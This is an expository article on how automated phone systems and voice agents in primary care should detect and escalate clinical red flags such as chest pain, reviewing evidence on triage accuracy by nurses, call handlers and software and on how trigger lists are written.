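# Mandatory red-flag escalation in automated clinical phone triage

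## What telephone triage is and what a red flag does in it

Telephone triage means deciding by phone how urgently a caller needs care and from whom. Britain, Australia, Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden run such services, and much of the work comes at night, on weekends and on holidays, when the usual practice is closed. Lake, Georgiou and colleagues (2017), in *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services*, describe the most common set-up as a nurse or doctor, very often in a call centre and using software that helps to assess the caller. Triage ends in a disposition rather than a diagnosis. The disposition may be an ambulance, the emergency department, a same-day visit or self-care, and according to NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways clinical enquiries management process*, it sets a time frame as well as a level of care.

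A red flag is a symptom, sign or circumstance that suggests a possible emergency but does not confirm one. In *Ambulance use for 'primary care' problems*, an ethnographic study of a UK ambulance service, one carer compared chest pain to a red flag that nobody ignores, but the pain in that case was muscular.

Software now answers some of these calls. Mandatory red-flag escalation is a safeguard that requires the automated system to pass the caller to a clinician or an emergency service as soon as a red flag comes up, whatever the call was about before.

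### One call, from greeting to disposition

Chest pain shows the difficulty. It made up 25% of the reasons for contact among potentially life-threatening cases in Norwegian out-of-hours care, according to *Reasons for encounter by different levels of urgency*. Yet only 1.5% to 10% of chest pain in primary care comes from an underlying heart condition, according to *Rationale and design of a cohort study evaluating triage*, the plan for a Dutch study.

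Suppose a 61-year-old man calls his doctor's practice to move Thursday's appointment. He adds that he would rather not come out because his chest has felt tight since breakfast.

In a short booking call, the caller hears a greeting, gives a name and a reason, and settles on a new date. A triage call opens in much the same way. At NHS 24, Scotland's telephone health service, the call handler starts by asking who callers are, where they are calling from and why, according to NHS 24's *During your call*. The location matters because an ambulance may have to find it. The next step in triage is to check for threats to life, whereas a booking call moves on to choosing a date.

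NHS Digital's *How it works* describes the sequence of three modules in NHS Pathways, the question software behind England's 111 urgent-care line. Module 0 covers consciousness, breathing, choking and fitting, along with some serious conditions that callers name themselves, such as heart attack, stroke or anaphylaxis. Callers who name one of these conditions are often right, so the designers gave them a fast route. If the answers are serious enough, they trigger an ambulance and the questions stop.

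Otherwise the call moves to Module 1, which opens with a picture of the body. The caller's main or worst symptom determines the set of questions, and each answer determines the next question. The questions run from most to least urgent, so a long interview generally means the problem is less urgent. The interview ends in a disposition or a transfer to a clinician, unless the call breaks off early. Module 2 is open only to in-house clinicians, who use it to check earlier assessments and take on calls too complex for a handler. The caller should also hear what to do if things get worse, which clinicians call safety netting. It is one item on the checklist that Graversen, Christensen and colleagues used to grade 1,294 recorded Danish calls in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners* (2020).

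The man's red flag takes effect when he gives his reason for calling. Whoever or whatever has answered should then stop booking the Thursday appointment and immediately check for threats to life. Module 0 rules out only some life-threatening conditions, and he has not said "heart attack", so on the published description he could well pass through it to Module 1. The chest questions there, which the booking sequence lacks, should identify his red flag near the start of the module.

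Triage services must also decide how much to ask before escalating. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that deal with patients, treats immediate escalation without extensive questioning as the correct response to clear emergency symptoms, such as chest pain. Someone must still decide in advance whether a phrase such as "tight since breakfast" counts as chest pain. A trigger is a red flag worded precisely enough for a system to act on, and a trigger list is the approved set of triggers, each with its required action.

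### Counting the errors in 100 calls

Triage can go wrong by assigning a case less urgency than it needs (under-triage) or more (over-triage). The other measures are easiest to explain with an invented sample of 100 calls, ten of them true emergencies.

| | True emergency | Not an emergency | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the call | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| System does not flag it | 1 | 72 | 73 |
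| All calls | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the system flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it does not flag, here 72 of 90, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged calls that are true emergencies, here 9 of 27, or one in three. The one missed emergency is under-triage, and the 18 false alarms are over-triage.

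Positive predictive value depends heavily on how rare emergencies are. With the same sensitivity and specificity but only 2 emergencies in 100 calls, about 8% of flagged calls would be real emergencies, and the clinician taking the transfers would get about eleven false alarms for each one.

Published under-triage rates depend on the denominator and on which errors are counted. The one missed emergency in the table is 1% of all calls but 10% of emergencies. Real triage also has more than two levels, so errors vary in severity. Graversen's assessors rated each decision on a seven-point scale, from severe under-triage, with a risk of severe consequences, through optimal triage to severe over-triage, where the chosen outcome seemed completely irrelevant. Graversen and colleagues found that nurses under-triaged 3.7% of calls when counting only moderate and severe errors, and 10.3% when including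 mild ones.

### Who or what decides

Six arrangements get confused with one another, and for safety the main difference between them is who or what settles the disposition.

When a nurse uses decision support (software that gives a human call-taker questions and a suggested disposition), the nurse makes the decision. In Dutch out-of-hours care, the triage nurse, supervised by a GP, picks one of 56 entry complaints, such as chest discomfort. After about five questions, the software generates an urgency level with a maximum response time, as *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the accuracy of telephone triage* describes. The nurse's judgement still matters a lot. *The effect of attitude to risk on decisions made by nurses* (O'Cathain, Munro and colleagues, 2007) started from the observation that nurses using such software vary in their decisions. Some of the research in *Exploring the role of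 nurses in after-hours telephone services in regional areas* warns nurses against following algorithms slavishly.

In *A qualitative study of employees' opinions on establishing a generic call-centre*, some staff wanted mandatory decision support for the sake of quality and equal treatment, while others thought it would interfere with clinical judgement. Earlier research gives some support to both views. Mandatory software may identify patients who understate their symptoms, but decision support can also produce over-triage.

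A trained non-clinician using decision support has much less discretion. On NHS 111 calls, the handler asks the questions and enters the answers, and the NHS Pathways algorithm determines the disposition unless a clinician advises or takes over. The lack of a single main symptom is enough reason for the handler to seek clinical advice. The Royal College of General Practitioners' page *NHS pathways national clinical governance group* puts the software's use at over 15 million assessments a year, including those of 111 online and half of England's ambulance services.

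A recorded menu leaves callers to decide whether they are having an emergency. NHS England's *Example phone messages and call scripts* offers practices a greeting that tells anyone with a medical emergency or a life-threatening injury to hang up and dial 999. The man with the tight chest has an appointment on Thursday and does not think he is having an emergency, so he stays on the line. Infinitus' *Introducing Clinical Escalations* makes the same criticism of such messages and adds that a recording cannot ask a follow-up question. The objection is sound, although Infinitus sells an alternative.

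In an online symptom checker, an algorithm makes the decision with no person listening. NHS 111 online uses the same algorithm as the phone line, according to its NHS page, but users have to pick the right topic from about 120. The AI tool for the NHS App is also a symptom checker because, according to LBC's *AI triage tool unveiled as part of NHS app*, it asks patients about their symptoms and directs them to a service. Checkers may leave out the most important questions. *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* reports that, on 37 written cases, four checkers asked an average of 36.9% of the relevant red-flag questions, compared with 71.8% for primary care physicians.

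An AI receptionist meant only for bookings is a voice agent, software that holds a spoken phone conversation with the caller. It isn't supposed to make clinical decisions, but it does decide whether a call is a booking, which matters a great deal. Products sold as AI receptionists may also offer triage. The marketplace listing for QuantumLoop Technologies' *EMMA AI*, a receptionist for GP practices, includes automated triage among its features, though the company's supplier profile on the same site lists it as "coming soon". Telecompaper's *Wavenet launches new AI Receptionist for GP practices* describes another product that asks triage questions and enters the answers into the practice's workflow for staff to review. With that product, staff make the decision, but only once they get to the answers.

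A voice agent that asks about symptoms can collect information for a nurse or decide the disposition itself. Orzechowski (2025), in *When AI picks up*, describes an agent from the software company Infermedica that collects symptoms before a nurse answers. He claims it takes three to four minutes off calls that typically last 11 to 15. The nurse still decides the disposition, although the agent influences the order in which nurses reach callers. Orzechowski also describes the agent working round the clock and guiding callers to a live nurse, self-care or emergency care. In that role the software decides the disposition, at least for callers who never reach the nurse.

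### Why a booking line needs red-flag rules

Even a booking-only receptionist needs red-flag rules, because callers mention symptoms whatever they rang for, and people with emergencies do ring their GP, where a receptionist usually answers. Between 22% and 56% of patients with acute stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a brief, stroke-like episode) contact a GP first, according to research cited by Mellor, Sheppard and colleagues (2015) in *Receptionist rECognition and rEferral of Patients with Stroke (RECEPTS)*.

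Mellor's team had actors place 520 calls to 52 practices around Birmingham. One caller asked for an appointment for a father whose face was lopsided and who had trouble speaking. Receptionists passed 69% of the calls on for immediate care. They did much better when the caller supplied the diagnosis. One script described vomiting, dizziness and double vision, which an expert panel had rated difficult to recognise, but the caller said "stroke", and 48 of 52 calls got an immediate response. Someone rearranging an appointment supplies no diagnosis. Only one of the 52 practices mentioned stroke as an emergency in its answerphone greeting, so the recorded message would rarely have helped either. Because the calls were scripted, they do not show how often a real booking call contains a red flag.

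*Patient safety in remote primary care encounters* describes a real case in which a patient mentioned feeling suicidal in a written request to renew a sick note. A receptionist working through routine administrative messages noticed this and moved the request to the urgent call-back list. The doctors there had told staff to mark a case as urgent when in doubt.

That receptionist was using judgement as well as a rule. British practices require no formal qualification for the job, and the receptionists interviewed for *You're only a receptionist, what do you want to know for?* (Litchfield, Gale and colleagues, 2023) said they relied on "common sense" to judge urgency. An AI receptionist built on a language model might well react too when a caller mentions a tight chest, but a practice cannot count on that unless someone has written the reaction down as a rule and tested it. NHS North East London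 (2026) tells practices that they must carry out clinical safety assurance on a virtual receptionist, even though its work may look purely clerical.

An agent may need to ask about symptoms the caller hasn't mentioned. *PatientAgentBench* lets an agent handle an administrative request without clinical probing if no red flag is present, unless the patient has significant comorbidities, takes three or more medications or has a high-risk condition such as heart failure. The agent should ask these patients at least a brief question, such as whether they have any new symptoms. If the man with the tight chest has heart failure, the agent should ask him this even if he has mentioned only Thursday.

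Infinitus instead runs a monitor alongside the voice agent that rates the severity of every turn of the conversation on a five-level scale, so it can reclassify a call about a prescription refill as an emergency partway through. The company reports that the monitor caught 100% of emergencies at one customer without over-triage, but this claim is unverified, and the company doesn't give the number of calls or its method of counting.

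What happens after the system detects a red flag depends on the kind of rule. A binding rule is an escalation rule that the automated system cannot override, postpone or talk the caller out of, so the man's handoff goes ahead even while he insists that he only wants a new date. An advisory alert is a warning that a person or system can ignore, so the conversation may return to finding him a slot on Friday.

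The Infinitus monitor could serve as either. Once a call reaches the top level, it stays there, but the customer chooses what happens next. The options include a warm transfer, in which the first party stays on the line until the next one has answered and heard the details, and a place in a nurse queue, which is a much weaker guarantee for a man who has had chest tightness since breakfast.

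## How safe telephone triage by people is

Nurses who triage patients by phone sometimes misjudge how urgent a call is, and an automated system that replaces them has to be at least as accurate as they are. Their published error rates range from well under 1% of calls to more than half, mostly because researchers have counted different things in different groups of callers.

### Three figures from one review

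*Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (Huibers et al., 2011) reviews 34 studies from 1989 to 2009, most of them American or British. It counts a call as unsafe if under-triage or a failure to refer could have harmed the patient. Triage was safe in 97% of calls from all kinds of patients (ten studies, 4,934 calls) and in 89% of calls from highly urgent patients (five studies, 1,266 calls). In ten other studies, simulated patients rang up and acted out a dangerous problem. Triage was safe in 46% of those calls, with individual studies ranging from 9% to 100%.

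The drop from 97% to 89% is largely because the two figures cover different groups of callers. If three callers in 100 have an emergency, a service that told all 100 to wait until Monday would miss every emergency and still be rated safe in 97% of calls. For real calls, the reviewers also counted over-triage as safe, so a service that sent everybody to hospital would score 100%. The 97% is therefore a poor measure of how staff handle red flags. The 89% is much closer to sensitivity because it covers only urgent patients, but it rests on few studies, and leaving out the one with the worst results raises it to 93%.

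Simulated calls differ from real ones in more than urgency. Their designers choose cases with a clear answer and agree on it beforehand, so any other decision counts as an error. With real calls, experts usually judge the decision afterwards and may accept several decisions as reasonable. Hindsight can also sway them, since a problem that sounded urgent on the phone often looks less urgent later. Only the three most recent simulated studies took place in out-of-hours primary care, while six tested emergency departments and urgent care settings. The 46% is therefore a poor estimate of how safe triage is on an ordinary night. Huibers and colleagues suggest that studies of real patients are more valid, though they grant that simulated calls allow more objective measurement.

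Simulated calls can reveal flaws in triage that outcome counts miss. For *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008) had simulated patients ring 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres undetected. The cases were of moderate or low urgency, which triage staff are known to judge less accurately than very urgent ones. Staff reached the appropriate outcome in 58% of calls, underestimated the urgency in 41% and overestimated it in 1%. On average, they asked 21% of the questions required by the agreed standard. The team had written sets of parallel cases that differed in the answer to one key question. These showed that a correct outcome doesn't prove triage was safe, because a call-taker who never asks the key question can still reach the right urgency by luck.

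### Non-clinicians and clinicians on the same calls

For a long time it was unclear whether nurses were safer on the phone than trained call handlers. *Safety of Clinical and Non-Clinical Decision Makers in Telephone Triage* (Wheeler, Greenberg and colleagues, 2015) criticised earlier studies for not separating the two groups. *An evaluation of service user experience, clinical outcomes and service use* (Sexton, Dale and Atherton, 2021) then set out a plan for the first systematic review of urgent care lines where staff use triage software. The review was published in 2022, and the review team has since cited it as showing that evidence on accuracy and safety is limited, particularly for non-clinicians.

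Many NHS 111 callers in England are triaged twice, so the two assessments can be compared. A call handler using NHS Pathways assesses them first. About half of all callers then go to an urgent care provider, where a clinician, typically a nurse, usually rings back and assesses them again with different software. In *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) linked 98,946 such calls to hospital records. The calls came from three providers in north-west England and were made between April 2019 and October 2020. In one in five calls, the patient attended an emergency department or was admitted to hospital within 24 hours of the second assessment.

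In the table, a rating of "care within two hours" or sooner counts as a flag, and emergency department attendance is the outcome. The sensitivity and specificity were calculated from the paper's published counts.

| | Call handler (first assessment) | Clinician (second assessment) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls flagged | 70,428 | 19,984 |
| Sensitivity | 78% | 49% |
| Specificity | 30% | 87% |
| Positive predictive value | 21% | 46% |

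With a cut-off of six hours, sensitivity rises to 93.5% for call handlers and 80.4% for clinicians. Call handlers catch more cases at every level of urgency, but they do so by flagging 71% of calls. Sexton and colleagues conclude that triage by call handlers alone cannot be recommended because it would send too much avoidable work to ambulances and emergency departments.

Clinicians underestimated the urgency of the sickest patients more often than call handlers did. Emergency department staff rated 3,003 of the patients as needing immediate or very urgent care. Clinicians had judged that 493 of these (16%) could wait more than six hours, compared with 159 (5%) for the call handlers. Because the second assessment is the one that counts for the patient, the clinicians' call-backs removed some of the safety that the handlers' caution had provided.

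This comparison is limited because it includes only calls that a handler had passed on. It leaves out the roughly 24% of 111 calls that go directly to emergency care and the 15% that end in self-care advice, which may include the handlers' best catches and worst misses. Lewis and colleagues, cited by Sexton's team, found that 11% of 111 callers told to look after themselves went to an emergency department within 48 hours, and that 37% of those were admitted to hospital. Attendance is also an unreliable measure of need. Patients tend to go where the last person they spoke to sent them, which inflates the clinicians' positive predictive value, and more than two-thirds of those who attended went home without admission. The study period also included the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. OneAdvanced, which supplied data, was a funding partner, and one of the researchers holds a post at Advanced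 Health and Care, though the team says that the company played no part in the design or analysis.

Clinicians under-triaged about 1.5% of calls, meaning they judged that the patient could wait more than six hours but the patient was admitted to hospital within a day. These cases made up 18.6% of all admissions. Many were probably harmless, since 63% of these patients left hospital within a day and a few had come in for planned treatment.

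Error rates varied widely between providers and between clinicians. All three providers had a similar mix of staff and used the same software. Yet the odds that a clinician had under-triaged a patient who was later admitted were 5.6 times as high at one provider as at another, after adjusting for the patient's symptoms and age and the time of the call. Individual clinicians differed even more. With the most extreme 5% left out, the odds for clinicians at the top of the range were about 16 times the odds for those at the bottom. Sexton and colleagues could not explain the variation, but mention training, supervision, workload and differences in the local population as possible reasons. This variation makes "as good as a nurse" an unreliable standard for testing an automated system, because the same system could easily meet it at one provider and fall far short at another.

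Comparisons among clinicians show the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. In *Factors associated with undertriage and overtriage in telephone triage*, Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) studied 405 calls to two Danish services about abdominal pain in patients aged 30 or over. Nurses under-triaged about half as often as GPs and over-triaged about four times as often. The nurses had to use decision-support software and the GPs had none, so the software may explain as much of the difference as the profession does. *Ease pediatric emergency department crowding in Switzerland* covered 556 children who came to emergency departments after a telephone consultation. Staff without paediatric training over-triaged most often (18.6%, against 8.3% for paediatric nurses) and under-triaged least often.

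### What the nurse adds to the software

The most relevant evidence for the man with the tight chest comes from a Dutch study. *Accuracy of telephone triage in primary care patients with chest discomfort* followed 2,023 people who called out-of-hours services with chest pain, pressure or tightness between 2014 and 2016. The researchers listened to the recorded calls and obtained each patient's eventual diagnosis from their GP, including letters from hospital specialists. Of these callers, 285 (14%) had a life-threatening condition, usually an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or the unstable angina that can precede one).

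The study separates the urgency the software proposed from the urgency the patient finally received. The software alone assigned high urgency, meaning a clinician should see the patient within an hour, to 73% of patients with a life-threatening condition. Nurses overruled it in 13% of calls, mostly to raise the urgency and often after consulting the supervising GP. Their changes raised sensitivity to 86% but lowered specificity from 43% to 34%, leaving 68.5% of all callers in the high-urgency group.

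Even so, 41 of the 285 dangerous cases received a low urgency. Most of the 41 were only one level below the cut-off, so those patients were delayed rather than dismissed. Staff gave a high urgency to 88.5% of patients with an acute coronary syndrome but only 74% of those with another life-threatening condition, such as a clot in the lung or a tear in the aorta.

An automated system that matched the Dutch software would achieve 73%, whereas the service achieved 86%. The software's score also partly reflects human skill, because a nurse chose the main complaint and entered the answers.

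### The complaints and hours in which people err

When Graversen and colleagues searched the literature for calls with a known risk of unsafe triage, they found seven studies, which pointed to these:

- abdominal pain
- chest pain
- difficulty breathing
- calls about infants
- calls about older patients
- calls at night

For practical reasons, the study covered only one complaint, abdominal pain. It set a minimum age of 30 to capture dangerous conditions whose symptoms are vague or vary widely, such as a heart attack, a tear in the aorta or acute pancreatitis. Experienced physicians, who did not know which service had taken a call, judged that staff had seriously under-triaged 7.9% of the abdominal-pain calls, compared with 5.5% of a random sample of 806 calls to the same services. For abdominal pain, the rate was 13.2% at night and 6.4% during the day and evening, but in the random sample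 the time of the call made no significant difference. The rate for abdominal pain was also higher among patients aged 60 and over than among younger ones (11.3% against 6.3%), but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

The English data show more under-triage at night too. The odds of under-triaging a patient who was later admitted were 1.7 times as high between midnight and 6 am as in the afternoon. They were also 1.7 times as high in calls of under five minutes as in calls of 10 to 15 minutes, perhaps because clinicians skipped questions. Weekends were no worse than midweek, and were better on one of the study's two measures. The hours after midnight may therefore be more of a problem than after-hours care as a whole.

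Sexton and colleagues found that, compared with abdominal pain, fever had the highest odds of under-triage on one measure and diarrhoea had the highest on the other. On the measure based on admission, breathlessness had lower odds than abdominal pain, which suggests that clinicians already take it seriously. Children under five made up over a third of the patients whom clinicians told to wait but the emergency department then rated very urgent, partly because so many calls concern small children. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, young age did not clearly raise the odds of under-triage.

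Chest pain belongs on the red-flag list because of the harm to patients when staff miss it. Earlier research cited in the Dutch chest study found that cardiovascular cases account for 46% of serious adverse events in Dutch out-of-hours care, most commonly missed heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths.

Nobody has established why people do worse at night. Graversen and colleagues suggest tiredness, or stricter gatekeeping when fewer staff and appointments are available. Fotland, Midtbø and colleagues (2024) reviewed 62 studies, most of them based on interviews, in *Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres*. Operators said that long queues make them talk faster and more mechanically and decide on less information. They also said that long shifts and night shifts made their conversations worse. An automated system does not tire, so it has the best chance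 of outperforming people in the small hours. That is a reason to test it then, but it doesn't show that the system would do better.

### Whether the phone is as safe as an examination

Fotland and colleagues also repeat an earlier review's conclusion that telephone triage raises no greater safety concern than face-to-face care. To show this properly, researchers would have to assign similar patients to the phone or to an examination, then follow both groups for deaths, admissions and late diagnoses. Little of the evidence comes from studies of this kind.

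Huibers and colleagues report on a 1998 controlled trial of nurse telephone consultation in out-of-hours care, in which 0.9% of the triaged patients and 0.8% of the control patients died. They call the difference significant, although it is only one death per thousand patients, and a second study found no difference. They also warn that studies of adverse events were often too small to detect a difference in outcomes. A small study that finds no difference in deaths is therefore weak evidence of safety.

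More recent studies have mostly followed callers without a control group. For Ireland's Health Research Board, Burns, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024) screened 10,687 records and kept 14 studies in *Safety and effectiveness of remote pre-hospital triage for appropriate emergency department attendances*. Only one was a randomised trial, and it concerned hereditary angioedema, a rare condition that causes attacks of swelling. The other 13 compared triage decisions with later health records or with ratings on a validated tool. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for every outcome.

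Three of the studies of general services counted deaths among callers whom staff had sent to less urgent care. Among young adults with chest pain, 0.02% died within seven days. Among callers aged 36 and over with chest pain, 0.2% died within 30 days. Among callers whom one service's staff judged not to need an ambulance, 0.12% died the same day, 0.8% within a week and 1.5% within 30 days. These rates are low, but the patients were very different, and none of the studies shows how many would have died if a doctor had examined the same people. *Regional Virtual Acute Care Helpline in Singapore* describes its safety outcomes as positive, with no intensive-care admissions within 72 hours. It also reports that 2.3% of patients died within 30 days, but it too has no comparison group, so a reader cannot tell whether that rate is good or bad.

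The results also depend on how long studies follow callers and where they look for them. Sexton's team stopped at 24 hours, so a heart attack that doctors recognised on the third day would not appear in their results. Burns and colleagues accepted studies that looked for patients only at participating hospitals and presumed that anyone who did not turn up had received safe triage, so a caller who died at home could count as safely triaged. The Dutch chest study did better by tracing the final diagnosis, though it could not obtain one for a further 972 callers.

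Poots, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and 'best-fit' framework synthesis of contributory factors*, collected 96 articles on the safety of telephone triage and found that few defined "safe". Most measured whether the advice was appropriate, usually in the opinion of a doctor or a panel. Others measured whether callers followed the advice, whether they entered hospital within one, three or seven days, or how many of the required questions staff had asked. One team considered a protocol safe if it under-triaged fewer than 15% of patients. Few articles drew on actual incidents or near misses. Most looked for causes in the individual worker or patient and gave little attention to the organisation or the physical workplace. The lack of attention to the organisation is a gap, given how much Sexton's providers differed.

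Estimates of how safe telephone triage is can differ a thousandfold depending on the measure. Huibers and colleagues cite one telephone service where 0.023% of calls involved a risk incident and another where 22% contained an error that could have threatened the patient's safety. Dutch out-of-hours triage software seems very safe when measured by the reported rate of serious adverse events in that care, which is 0.006%, but the same software, with nurses correcting it, gave too low an urgency to 14% of callers with a life-threatening cause of chest discomfort. Both figures can be true because few callers are in danger, many who get the wrong urgency seek help again, and most conditions leave some time to correct a mistake.

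The best argument that telephone triage is as safe as face-to-face care is that face-to-face triage is also imperfect. In six studies, emergency department nurses using the Manchester Triage System face to face gave a high urgency to between 70% and 80% of patients with an acute coronary syndrome. Dutch telephone nurses did so for 88.5%. The patients and the urgency scales differed, so this does not show that telephone triage is better. An error is also less dangerous in a waiting room, where staff can notice a patient getting worse, than at home. This evidence does not prove that telephone triage is as safe, and the error rates for callers with red flags are too high to assume that it is.

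### Voice agents and nurses on the same calls

None of the studies cited so far compares an autonomous voice agent with nurses on the same real calls. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, which reviews research on a broader range of AI tools, reports under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and found no study that reported a serious adverse event attributable to the AI. The 2% comes from a study that counted under-triage only where it could do harm. The callers, definitions and follow-up all differ from those behind the 3.7% for Danish nurses and the 1.5% for English clinicians, so comparing the review's rates with these would be the same mistake as comparing Huibers's 97% with the 46%.

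A fair test would have the agent and the nurses triage the same calls without seeing each other's decisions, then trace what happened to every patient. It would need very many calls, since dangerous misses are rare. It would also have to compare the agent and the nurses at the same rate of over-triage, because an agent that flagged every caller with chest discomfort would catch every heart attack among them. To beat the Dutch nurses, an agent would have to find more than 86% of the life-threatening cases while giving a high urgency to no more than 68.5% of callers.

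## Writing the list of red flags

A service has to list the emergencies an agent should catch before it can measure how many the agent does catch. Few services need to write this list from scratch, because four established sets of protocols already cover red flags for human call-takers: Schmitt-Thompson in North America, NHS Pathways in England, the Netherlands Triage Standard (NTS), and SmED on Germany's urgent-care line, 116117. However, these protocols are designed for a trained person at the screen and leave part of the work to that person.

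### Threats to life first

Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User’s Guide* (2026) covers 268 protocols for adults and 265 for children, most built around a symptom such as cough or vomiting. The nurse first asks the questions for which a "yes" would call for an ambulance. The protocol then prompts the nurse to switch if another protocol fits better, and lists the remaining questions from the most urgent to those about problems that patients can treat at home. The first "yes" determines the disposition, and the nurse can then stop because the examining doctor will take the rest of the history. Within one level of urgency, nurses may ask questions in any order and skip any the caller has already answered, but they must have an answer to every question at that level before moving to the next.

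NHS Pathways follows the same order through its modules. *Sachstandsbericht* (Graf von Stillfried, Czihal and Meer, 2019) describes a similar opening for SmED. Staff first ask whether there is an emergency and, if so, hand the call to the 112 ambulance line at once. Otherwise they choose one of 85 common complaints, and the software can put the questions that could raise the urgency at the top of the screen. Staff may stop asking questions once the answers reach the highest possible urgency.

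The Dutch standard starts with airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness, then moves to the complaint. At that stage, an answer or set of answers leads to an urgency from U0 (the highest) to U5, and separate conditions determine the next step, such as an ambulance or a visit to the GP.

Asking the ambulance questions first keeps the wait short for the callers in most danger. It also means that nobody should be told to "see a doctor tomorrow" until the call-taker has ruled out the need for an ambulance. The answers rarely lead to an ambulance. In Berlin in the third quarter of 2016, before SmED, staff on the urgent-care line passed 165 of 32,401 callers straight to the ambulance service, about one in 200. A designer who wants shorter calls may therefore be tempted to drop these questions, but they are the part of the protocol that matters most for red flags.

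### Who approves the questions, and on what evidence

Schmitt-Thompson's physician authors revise the protocols every year with panels of triage nurses, call-centre directors and specialists. In *Why STCC?*, Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content cites peer-reviewed articles showing consistent call management, but concedes that published research is often lacking. It fills some of the gaps with unpublished quality studies from call centres.

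In England, paramedics, nurses and doctors with a background in urgent care write the content of NHS Pathways. Senior clinicians from the medical royal colleges scrutinise it in a group that the Royal College of General Practitioners hosts. Before changing a question, the team considers how the change would affect call length and demand for ambulances, according to NHS Digital. It then checks the logic, runs test scenarios and has a few services try the new version on live calls. The content follows guidelines from NICE (England's guideline body), the UK Resuscitation Council and the UK Sepsis Trust, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Health Services*.

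The Dutch process is the easiest to inspect. A board of seven people from out-of-hours GP care, ambulance services and emergency departments decides by consensus. Stichting NTS's *Verantwoording doorgevoerde aanpassingen in versie 11.10* (2025) gives the date and grounds for each decision. The board follows professional guidelines where they exist and otherwise relies on research or expert opinion. For example, it removed "fluid or blood from the ear" from the head-injury questions on expert opinion alone, because a skull base fracture very rarely causes this without other symptoms. Stichting NTS also commissioned Nivel's *Veranderingen in de urgentietoekenning door de triagist na wijzigingen in de triagecriteria*, a study of how criteria changes in 2018 and 2019 altered the urgency that triagists assigned.

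SmED adapts a Swiss system whose medical rules draw partly on a University of Bern project called "Red Flags", which combined literature searches with expert consensus. An advisory board of practising doctors and emergency-medicine societies recommends changes. Two of the three people who wrote the 2019 account ran the institute that was introducing SmED, and the third ran the Swiss company that owns the original.

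SmED has also had the most direct safety test of the four. G-BA's *DEMAND Ergebnisbericht* (2024), an exploratory study of its introduction on the phone line and at walk-in desks, found no rise in deaths, but it used aggregated figures and did not follow individual patients. Slagman, Bremicker and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of an Automated Decision Aid for the Further Referral*, then tested the walk-in version on 1,840 adults in two university emergency departments. The software rated 66% of them as more urgent than the treating doctors did. Even so, experts judged that its advice could have endangered 49 patients (2.7%), above the team's preset limit of 1%. Nobody acted on the advice, and staff in normal use could have overruled it. The patients had also gone to a hospital rather than phoned, so the 2.7% is not an error rate for 116117.

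Even if each question is well justified, the list as a whole may not work. The Dutch software uses guideline-based criteria, but in the chest-discomfort study it missed dangerous cases that nurses then caught. A service that adopts one of these protocols still has to find out how many such cases it misses, even though its content has been well reviewed.

### What a free-flowing conversation loses

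A voice agent built on a language model can let callers talk as they like. Suppose the man with the tight chest tells it about Thursday, then the parking, then his chest. The agent may respond sensibly to all of this and still have no information on whether he is sweating or whether the tightness spreads to his arm. The fact that he didn't mention these symptoms doesn't mean he doesn't have them. When a nurse using a protocol reaches the routine questions, anyone can infer that the caller answered no to the urgent ones, but a free conversation doesn't allow that inference. A reviewer who listens to the recording also has no fixed sequence to check it against. And because there is no set stopping point, the agent may keep collecting details after the caller has said enough to justify a transfer.

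The fixed order does not require a rigid interview, as long as the nurse gets the answers. Schmitt-Thompson nurses start with an open invitation such as "Tell me more about your sore throat" and aim to learn the most serious symptom within a minute. An automated system could work the same way by marking each life-threat question "yes", "no" or "unknown" while the caller talks, and refusing any less urgent disposition while one remains unknown. This design is plausible, but a service would have to test it against the fixed order before relying on it.

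A written protocol also leaves out the judgment that the nurse adds. Stichting NTS omits the caller's circumstances and other alarm signals from its written criteria because it expects triagists always to weigh them. Triagists can also set the urgency manually. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content wants a patient who sounds very sick or weak to come in immediately, even if the answer to every question is "no". The NHS Pathways instructions for use restrict the software to trained, accredited users and prohibit any use beyond the licence.

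A company that loads one of these protocols into a voice agent therefore gets only the written part. Someone must either write triggers for the rest or have the agent pass doubtful calls to a person. The Dutch foundation faces a similar problem as it takes over the content of a self-triage app, although a professional will still do the final triage, according to the Dutch trade outlet Skipr.

### The parts of a usable trigger

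A trigger starts with a finding, such as pain, pressure or tightness in the chest, and adds qualifiers that determine when the finding counts. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Call Prioritization Index (CPI v2) Table* (2020), which non-clinical call staff use to decide how fast to get a caller to a nurse, varies the time limit for a fever by age. An otherwise healthy adult can wait 30 minutes, but someone over 60 can wait only 15. In a baby under three months, a fever is a red flag with a limit of five minutes.

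Onset can matter even more. In Schmitt-Thompson's adult protocol for neurological problems, sudden one-sided numbness that is still present calls for an ambulance, while one-sided weakness that developed over days or weeks calls for an immediate visit to the practice. "Sudden" means that the symptom reached its worst within seconds or minutes, and patients can often recall what they were doing when it began. Pregnancy, medication, recent treatment and medical history can also be qualifiers. For chest pain, the Dutch standard now has a criterion for factors that raise urgency, including cocaine use and previous heart trouble.

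The trigger also needs to include the wording that callers use. Protocols for nurses can omit it because the nurse translates what the caller says into clinical terms. The Dutch board permits medical jargon in its texts on the assumption that triagists are trained to understand it. Schmitt-Thompson tests its search words and updates them every year, but nurses type these words to find a protocol. An automated system needs many entries in callers' own words, such as "tight since breakfast".

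The required action should specify who takes the call and how it reaches them, because "escalate" is too vague. For high-risk symptoms, the Schmitt-Thompson table allows either an immediate transfer or a place in the nurse's queue, depending on the call centre's policy, and a binding rule must specify one. The action also needs a time limit, because without one nobody can tell whether the handoff was late.

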